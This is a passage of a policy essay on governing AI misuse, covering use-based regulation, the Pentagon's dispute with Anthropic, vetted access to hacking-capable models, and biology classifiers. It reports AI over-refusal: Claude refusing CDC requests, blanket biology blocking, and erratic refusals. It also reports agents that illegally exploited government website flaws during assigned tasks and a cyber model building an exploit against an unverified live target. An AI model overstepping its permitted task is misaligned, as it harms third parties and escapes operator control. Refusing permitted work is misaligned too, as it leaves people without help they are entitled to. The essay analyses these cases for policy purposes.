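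Courts fill the remaining gaps as disputes arise. A judge deciding the recruitment case would know what the vendor promised, what the manager did and who was harmed, all of which lawmakers had to guess. But the judgment may come years after the ranking, and companies have to act in the meantime. They can divide responsibility by contract, though contractual limits can also be disputed, as happened between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

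### Regulating uses precisely

In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, New York University professors Dhar and Sedoc (2026) propose regulating particular uses of AI rather than AI itself. They argue that developers cannot guarantee how AI systems will behave, so regulators should specify what each use requires, including how much a system's answers may vary.

Dhar and Sedoc's evidence comes from DBOT, a system they built to value companies in the style of their colleague Aswath Damodaran. Given the same information twice, Damodaran reaches the same valuation, but DBOT may not. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of the average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one valuation in 20 differs from the average by more than 14%. An investor can decide whether that is acceptable. Dhar and Sedoc would accept more variation in the design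 of a house than in financial or mental health advice.

Dhar and Sedoc take finance as their model. After US regulators fined brokers and banks in the 1990s, new rules brought more transparency, and financial firms created compliance departments to prevent foreseeable harm. Dhar and Sedoc expect the same to happen in AI. A companion chatbot might need to check users' ages and detect when they are at risk, while a financial tool might have to disclose its expected variation. Their claim that AI companies have no compliance departments because there are no regulations to comply with is wrong for companies operating in the EU, where providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025.

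Regulating conduct works well for recruitment. A rule against discriminatory hiring applies to the employer whether a manager uses an office agent, specialised software or a spreadsheet, so nobody has to predict which tool the manager will choose. A regulator can find the employer and examine its decisions. Much of financial regulation works the same way, since the regulator knows which firms it supervises and can inspect their records.

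Variation is a less useful measure, even here. An agent that always puts older applicants last has no variation but is unfair. Measuring variation also requires repeating the same task, as Dhar and Sedoc did with DBOT. A vendor can test a general office agent on a thousand common tasks before selling it and still miss the one a manager invents later.

Finance is a poor model for regulating misuse by people who hide what they are doing. A bank knows that it is offering a loan and can follow the rules for loans. An attacker will not tell the developer that he is planning a burglary, so the developer cannot know which rules apply. Precise rules for security testing would mainly help honest testers understand their obligations.

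With AI agents, misuse can occur without anyone choosing it. Dhar and Sedoc open with Anthropic's disclosure that some of its agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites. They present this as proof that regulators should focus on uses, but a rule about an agent's assigned task may not cover the steps it takes to complete that task, which makes this a difficult case for their proposal. A Harvard technology expert interviewed in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert* also wants policymakers to decide what AI should be for and who is accountable. However, the expert is concerned about truly autonomous agents and cites the intrusion at Hugging Face.

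Rules for uses could still make someone answerable for what an agent does if they covered the permissions the operator gives it as well as the task it is assigned. The employer that bought the office agent may not foresee that a manager will use it to rank applicants, but the employer can deny the agent access to the folder that holds the applications.

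## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

Even a developer that knows who its users are can disagree with them about what they should be allowed to do. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over two possible uses of Claude. The department is a known customer with legal authority to use force. Checking its credentials could not have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about what counts as misuse.

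### The February deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those bans were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

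That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he told Dario Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

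If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the demand and called the threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

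On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement, but no deal followed.

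### Who should decide

The department holds that elected officials and the law determine how the armed forces use their equipment. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic, and the company cannot know what a future emergency will require. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call to ask for an exception to one of the company's bans. Such calls would have covered situations nobody foresaw when writing the contract, but a commander under attack might not be able to wait for an answer.

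In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system.

Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions. It objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, mainly because it considered current AI too unreliable to run them. Amodei wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he had offered to work with the department on making the AI more reliable. Tests could narrow this part of the dispute, since both sides want weapons that hit the right target, though they might still disagree about how many errors to accept.

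Testing would not help with surveillance, where Amodei argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. An "all lawful uses" contract would allow this until Congress or a court forbade it. Anthropic's ban would apply sooner, but a private company would be setting a limit that lawmakers had not.

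Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's bans on these uses would have done little to limit the department in the short run. But Parnell's assurance may not cover Amodei's example of buying commercial records, because officials who consider such purchases lawful may not call them mass surveillance.

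PPC Land reports that Amodei has said Anthropic already supported 98 to 99% of potential uses. In a war, however, one excluded use could matter more to the Pentagon than many permitted ones.

Other developers appear to have been more willing to accept the department's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI made a new agreement with the department after the break, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo. The California court's order does not specify what the layer would block or whether the department could remove it, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's limits differ from Anthropic's. If a competitor will supply a similar model without the bans, Anthropic's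 refusal keeps Claude out of those uses but may not prevent them.

### Two rulings on the designation

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied a law about sabotage by an adversary.

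The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against court interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

The two courts disagreed about whether there was reason to fear that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. Michael had warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the department had deployed it, the government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage, noting that the department tests each new model before using it and that the government was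 still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. The majority in Washington considered the fear reasonable. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing work the department considered authorised.

The rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. The Washington decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin rejected the much wider order against doing any business with Anthropic. Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI, and Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was already preparing to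 move all its classified AI work off Claude.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former officials supported the request. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

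### What a contract can enforce

Anthropic's bans depended on the department keeping its promises. The California court found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. The military version has a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company also cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. Hegseth therefore overstated the effect of the terms during an operation when he spoke of a veto. If Anthropic later learned of a breach, it could go to court or refuse to supply its next model.

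To learn of a breach, Anthropic would have to rely on the department, its contractors or the press. A customer that considered only its own interests would keep to the terms when

probability of discovery × cost of discovery > benefit of the breach.

Suppose the customer would gain 10 units of value by breaking the terms and lose 100 if the supplier found out and withdrew. The risk of losing the supplier then gives the customer a reason to comply only if the chance of discovery exceeds 10%. That chance may be far lower in classified work, and a department that can replace its supplier within months has less to lose. Officials may still comply because they respect contracts or because their own lawyers would object.

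A supplier can lose a customer's trust just by asking how its product was used. An Anthropic executive once asked how a contractor's software had used Claude in an operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, but Michael cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

### Maven and the Minab school

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the deadline. The US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with a platform that ran Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). The platform was Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Claude's exact role is unclear. George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) cites two unnamed sources for Claude's use in the war and notes that the Pentagon had not explained how it was using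 the system.

On that first day, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, Bloomberg). He nevertheless said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because "a human made that final call, not Claude" (quoted by Amnesty International USA). Anthropic could not see the operation, so it could not independently confirm this.

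It is also unclear what the terms prohibited. A week before the strike, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic banned "lethal" and "kinetic" uses, which seem to cover missile strikes. The California court's description of the terms includes no such ban, and Amodei judged the strike only by whether a human had made the decision.

Accounts of the attack's cause differ. In March, Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* relayed a New York Times report that outdated targeting data might have led to a mistaken US strike. The newspaper cited officials and a preliminary investigation. Channel 4 News added that nobody yet knew for certain who was responsible.

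OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, goes further and blames a military AI system, "reportedly Claude". The entry is poor evidence, because an AI system wrote its summary and its explanation says that no direct harm had occurred. By June the Pentagon had still not released its own investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. Nobody has publicly established whether Claude helped select the school or how carefully anyone checked the target.

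If outdated data did cause the strike, Anthropic's two bans would not have prevented it, even with perfect enforcement. The ban on autonomous weapons requires a human decision, but not accurate data or enough time to check it. If 1,000 targets were spread evenly over 24 hours, one person reviewing them all would have 86 seconds for each, while twenty people working in parallel would have nearly 29 minutes. The protection a human decision provides therefore depends on how many people review the targets and how long they have. These figures do not show that the military's checks were hasty, because it may have reviewed many targets before the war.

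### Three ways to enforce a limit

A supplier can write limits into a contract or train them into the model, and a customer can build them into its own systems. Each method leaves a different party in control.

| Method | Who controls it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Supplier and customer, by agreement | They can cover any use the parties can describe | The supplier may never learn of a breach |
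| Trained behaviour | The supplier, until delivery | It works where the supplier cannot see the requests | The model may be unable to recognise the use |
| Restrictions in the customer's system | The customer | They can block an action whatever the model produces | The customer can remove them |

Trained refusals would still work inside a classified network, but the model would lack much of the context it needs to judge a request. A request to identify vehicles in a satellite image can look the same whether an officer or an autonomous weapon will act on the answer. The model may also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

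The department still feared that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and policy judgements into Claude. A supplier that relied on trained limits would therefore need to disclose them and let the customer test them before deployment. Doing so would make surprises less likely, but the customer could still reject the limits and buy another model.

Restrictions inside the department's own systems would depend less on Claude's judgement. Software could require an officer's approval before a weapon fires, or block Claude's access to databases about Americans. These controls would work well against mistakes and individual employees who exceed their authority, but much less well against a decision by the department's leaders, who could order staff to change the settings.

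Outside inspectors could make such a change harder to hide. Congress is better placed than Anthropic to provide them, since it oversees the department and answers to voters. It can also withhold money. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill limiting Hegseth's travel funds until he released the Minab investigation.

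## Vetted access to models that can hack

People agree much more about what counts as misuse in computer security than the Pentagon and Anthropic did about military AI. The difficulty is telling a hired tester from an attacker. With vetted access, the developer checks a user's identity and purpose before the conversation starts and gives a less restricted model only to those who pass.

### What a credential changes

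In the thousand-request example, 950 honest users and 50 dishonest ones send the same words. Suppose 90% of the honest users and 2% of the dishonest ones hold a credential from the developer. The last column of the table shows how the blocking rule applies to each group.

| Group | Honest | Dishonest | Share dishonest | Block if helping one burglar does more harm than refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
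| Everyone | 950 | 50 | 5% | 19 honest users |
| With a credential | 855 | 1 | 0.1% | 855 honest users |
| Without a credential | 95 | 49 | 34% | 2 honest users |

The developer can now answer people who have a credential and refuse those who don't. This turns away 95 honest users instead of 950 and still stops 49 of the 50 burglars.

Honest users are 45 times as likely as dishonest ones to have the credential (90% divided by 2%). In the earlier example, they were only three times as likely to claim permission without proof, and that difference disappeared once burglars learned to make the claim. A credential stays useful only while it is easy for testers to get and hard for burglars.

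Neither is guaranteed. If only 30% of honest users hold a credential, perhaps because the application is slow, then refusing everyone without one turns away 665 honest users, seven times as many as before. If burglars steal enough accounts to raise their share from 2% to 20%, ten of the 865 people with credentials are dishonest, or 1.2%. The calculation also counts only one request per person. A burglar with a single stolen account could send 100 requests, more than a tenth of credentialed traffic. Each request could do more harm than before, because the credential unlocks a stronger model.

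Insiders are harder to guard against. An employee who passes every check and later attacks a client has a genuine credential, so stricter initial checks would not stop him. The developer can only limit how many people share an approval and monitor how they use it.

### When restrictions are justified

The idea behind vetted access is older than AI models that can hack. In 2022 the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described an approach he called structured access, in which the developer lets people use a model on servers it controls instead of publishing it for anyone to download. The developer can then restrict how people use the model, and users cannot modify it to remove the restrictions. Vetted access adds different limits for different users. Both approaches fail if the model leaks, because nobody can withdraw access to a copy on an attacker's computer.

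Anderljung and Hazell asked when restrictions on AI capabilities are worthwhile. They describe a misuse-use trade-off, in which a measure that makes a model less useful to attackers tends to make it less useful to everyone else. In the example, refusing all 1,000 people turns away 19 honest users for each burglar stopped. Refusing only those without a credential turns away about two for each.

They also treat misuse as a chain of steps that society can interrupt at several points. Before an attack on a server, a developer can deny the attacker a capable model. During the attack, the server's owner can detect the intrusion and limit the damage. Afterwards, police can prosecute the attacker and the owner can restore lost data. Restrictions on capabilities apply at the start of the chain and include controlling who uses a model and for what, filtering its answers, making the answers traceable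 to a user, and limiting the resources needed to build such a model.

Anderljung and Hazell consider these restrictions justified when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and a targeted intervention is available. Models that can hack plausibly meet the harm condition, at least when the target could be a hospital or a power grid. Requiring credentials is well targeted if few attackers can get them. It is more debatable whether other measures are insufficient, because owners who patched their software quickly enough would have less need for restrictions on AI.

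### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Members could use it to search their own and open-source software for flaws and to try to break into their own systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

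On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

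Glasswing therefore selected members largely by how much depended on their software. Since 6 October, Anthropic has instead provided most access through its Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals apply to the program, which has three tiers.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
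| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, the newest model, so an independent researcher with a paid account can now apply to use a stronger model than the one Anthropic restricted to about 50 organisations in April.

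The checks become stricter with each tier. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual needs a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe the intended work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number and attests to its account security. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm also needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller firm can qualify if it registered as a business at least a year ago, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and can show a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

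Approval relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards but does not remove them. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier. Only the tiers above Defense Access allow requests for new exploits. Classifiers therefore still have to screen requests, using limits suited to the user's job, and Anthropic warns that they will sometimes block permitted work.

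The 30-day data retention that began with Mythos 5 still applies by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, the verification programme also requires that staff can review conversations that automated systems flag. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control.

Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion, but Anthropic's programme page gives no total for the three tiers. Reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. The target for Defense Access is two days, which could still be too long during an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, so a company would need approval before an attack.

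### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started with weaker models and far more people. Its programme, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April the company began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to SecurityBrief. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.4 trained for defensive work.

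In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red gives approved users specialised models for authorised security testing and exploit development.

The two tiers differ greatly in what they let users do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models fulfil advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, fulfilled 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, fulfilled 95.0%. Blue removed the filters around the model, but the model's own training still made it refuse. OpenAI chose requests from offensive security work, so the test probably understates how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

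Individuals can apply only for Blue and must be at least 18. OpenAI checks their identity and has required them to use hardware security keys since September. Organisations describe their security work and the systems they expect to use, and OpenAI may ask for more evidence that they are trustworthy. Users must accept a policy that bans hacking without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. OpenAI monitors their activity, and approval does not by itself exempt them from data retention.

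By late November, what a user could do depended heavily on the model's age. OpenAI reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol for Blue users, but the newer GPT-6.2 models kept their standard safeguards unless the organisation had Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, required a further approval on top of Red. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that it went first to a small number of customers. The newsletter CyberMaterial reported in June that a similarly small group, about 30 partners, had an earlier restricted release, the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber.

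Anthropic offers independent researchers its newest Mythos model with some safeguards relaxed, while OpenAI generally reduces refusals on its newest models only for organisations.

### Identity is not authorisation

A trustworthy security professional can still attack the wrong server. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to try a known exploit on a live target, identified only by its web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered safer checks instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and verified it on a test service. Nothing in the request showed that the user was allowed to test that address. OpenAI relied on having vetted the user, who had agreed to test only systems they owned or had permission to test.

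Anthropic comes closer to checking authorisation. When a company's in-house red team applies, it must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic does not check the permission for each test. The hired tester in the server example works for a firm that needs Red Team Access and then separate approval to use Claude for clients. Even then, the programme does not require the server's owner to confirm the job to Anthropic.

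A developer could ask for such confirmation before unlocking the model for each target. This would stop an approved tester from using it against other servers, but it would slow down urgent work and give the developer a list of which companies were testing which systems.

According to *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help if an agent moves onto another server by mistake, but not if the user sets a scope that includes somebody else's server.

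### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By late May, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough, since the versions differed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but it suggests that the stronger model helped Mozilla find more flaws.

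Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives a better idea of how reliable such findings are. Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were serious.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, of which 75 (14%) had been patched. The figure was low partly because many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

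Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says these repairs went faster than those to open-source software largely because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. The customers' flaws may have been less serious, so the totals are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that many organisations could improve their security considerably without a restricted model, if they had people to make the repairs.

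Some of OpenAI's early results come from its own staff, who used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined. Google fixed the more prominent one. The staff also found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, and OpenAI was still working to disclose and repair them in August.

These figures count flaws, so they show that vetted users did useful work with the models but not how many attacks the restrictions prevented. Fixing a flaw that no attacker would have found prevents no harm, and nobody knows how many of the 10,000 flaws are of that kind.

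### Who is left out

Anthropic has written that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Glasswing's 200 members were at most a thousandth of that number. The early members were mostly large and well funded. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, described the programme at launch as limited to a few major technology companies.

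One reply is that members' work protects people who never use the model. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a clinic in a poor country gets the same update as a bank in New York. But the clinic has to install the update, and Mozilla cannot fix the clinic's own badly configured server. Organisations with few technical staff depend most on shared software and are often slowest to update it.

Both companies have since funded wider access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment in September for subsidised access, training and technical support, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security in August and let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5. Training and support may matter more than credits to organisations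 with nobody to act on the results.

Money does not remove the geographical barrier. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported in June that only a small number of Indian organisations, whose names were undisclosed, had access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the factors Anthropic considers, including an applicant's legal and regulatory environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel the applicant to share access. A hospital could therefore be refused access because of its government. Anthropic has a legitimate reason for caution, since a hospital might be unable to refuse an order from its country's intelligence service, but a refusal still leaves the hospital's patients without the protection.

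### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) objects that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's launch partners, which gave them an advantage over competitors outside the programme. Public bodies could also have to wait for access. CISA, the US government's cyberdefence agency, got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, about two months after the launch, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

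Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic reviews that application too. OpenAI also decides who qualifies, and buying its products does not guarantee approval.

Somebody has to decide who gets access, and a developer can act faster than a regulator and knows more about its model. The published requirements for Anthropic's tiers also leave less room for favouritism than the original choice of partners did. For Defense Access, they answer much of the objection, because an ordinary security team can see what it needs to provide. They are a less convincing answer for Specialized Access, which has no target review time and involves the US government in every decision.

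Government involvement makes the process more accountable to American voters but not to foreign applicants. It also makes access less predictable. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that even approved organisations lost Mythos 5 during the June export controls and needed US permission to get it back. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like this. Such a body could hear appeals and would not be choosing among its own customers, though it would probably decide more slowly.

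### How long the advantage lasts

Critics can also argue that vetting delays misuse only briefly, because other developers will soon have equally capable models. In June, Anthropic itself expected many other companies to match Mythos within six to 12 months and warned that some might release their models without adequate safeguards.

Mythos Preview started with a lead. The research group Epoch AI compared results on about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits. But OpenAI's models improved quickly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems in the company's tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework, after rating its earlier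 models one level lower.

By November, Anthropic listed GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on a test of simulated attacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models faced different tasks, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that OpenAI came close to Anthropic's previous model within about seven months of Glasswing's launch.

An equally capable open-weight model would end the defenders' advantage because attackers could run it without anybody's approval, whereas a competitor that also vets its users would not. How much defenders gain before such a model is released depends on how quickly they fix flaws. Suppose they have six months and find 10,000 serious flaws but can fix only 1,000 a month. When attackers catch up, 4,000 flaws will still be open. Finding more flaws would not reduce that number, but fixing about 1,700 a month would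 bring it to zero.

The case for strict vetting weakens as freely available models improve, because refusing an attacker prevents less harm. Refusing honest users still harms them, and may harm them more because they face better-equipped attackers. A developer should then relax the checks on its older models and keep the strictest checks for abilities that attackers cannot yet get elsewhere. OpenAI already does something similar by reducing refusals on GPT-6 Sol for Blue users while requiring separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

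## Biology: blocked topics, removed knowledge and controlled materials

Biologists often have no one who can confirm that their work is legitimate, as a server's owner can for a hired security tester. Legitimate research may also require a dangerous step. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples to explain why helpful and harmful requests are hard to tell apart. It adds that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

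Mistakes can also do far more harm than in computer security, because nobody can recall a contagious pathogen the way a server's owner can restore lost data from a backup. *H* in the blocking rule may therefore be so large that blocking is right even when almost everyone who asks is honest.

Anthropic concluded from its tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities available nowhere else. However, it is uncertain how much a model adds to what such a user could already do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the company's finding on chemical and biological risk for a later model relies largely on subjective evidence. Outsiders reviewed a version of that model for other risks, such as autonomy, but Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological risk.

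### Blocking the topic

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. A patient asking about a blood test could lose access to Fable as easily as a virologist. Anthropic expected complaints, but argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

The classifier learns from a written set of rules about what to block and allow. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. On 7 August, the company announced that in its tests, Fable now passed about 85% fewer biology questions to another model.

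The change helped patients, students and clinicians most. Fable can now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare professionals with more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Better rules could solve the patient's problem because her question differs visibly from a weapon-maker's, so Anthropic could write an exception once it saw the classifier blocking such questions. It can't do that for honest toxicologists, whose requests may match a poisoner's word for word. The announcement also doesn't include the rate at which the new classifier misses dangerous requests. Anthropic narrowed the safety margin at the same time, so some of the extra access may have reduced security.

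Another weakness of the fallback is that the second model keeps improving. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but Opus 5.5 is generally available. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 stronger safeguards than earlier Opus models because it is more capable, so some biologists who had relied on Opus began to get refusals from it too.

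bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes one of them. The question concerned a laboratory method for removing human DNA from patients' samples so that sequencing can pick out the microbes causing an infection. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, as did four leading open-weight models. The molecular biologist who had written the question gave Opus 5 a mark of 75%, while two of the open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, earned 85% at their highest settings. DeepSeek's answer took under four minutes and cost five cents.

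One question marked by one expert isn't enough to rank the models, but it does show that one refusal prevented almost no harm, since anyone could get a good answer elsewhere for a few cents. The author also found Claude's refusals erratic. In one week, Opus declined to explain basic genetics terms but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

### Checking the person

A developer that can't reliably tell legitimate biology requests from dangerous ones can try to vet the researchers instead. Anthropic has exempted some users from its biology classifiers since at least May 2025. According to a report the company published that month, staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected information.

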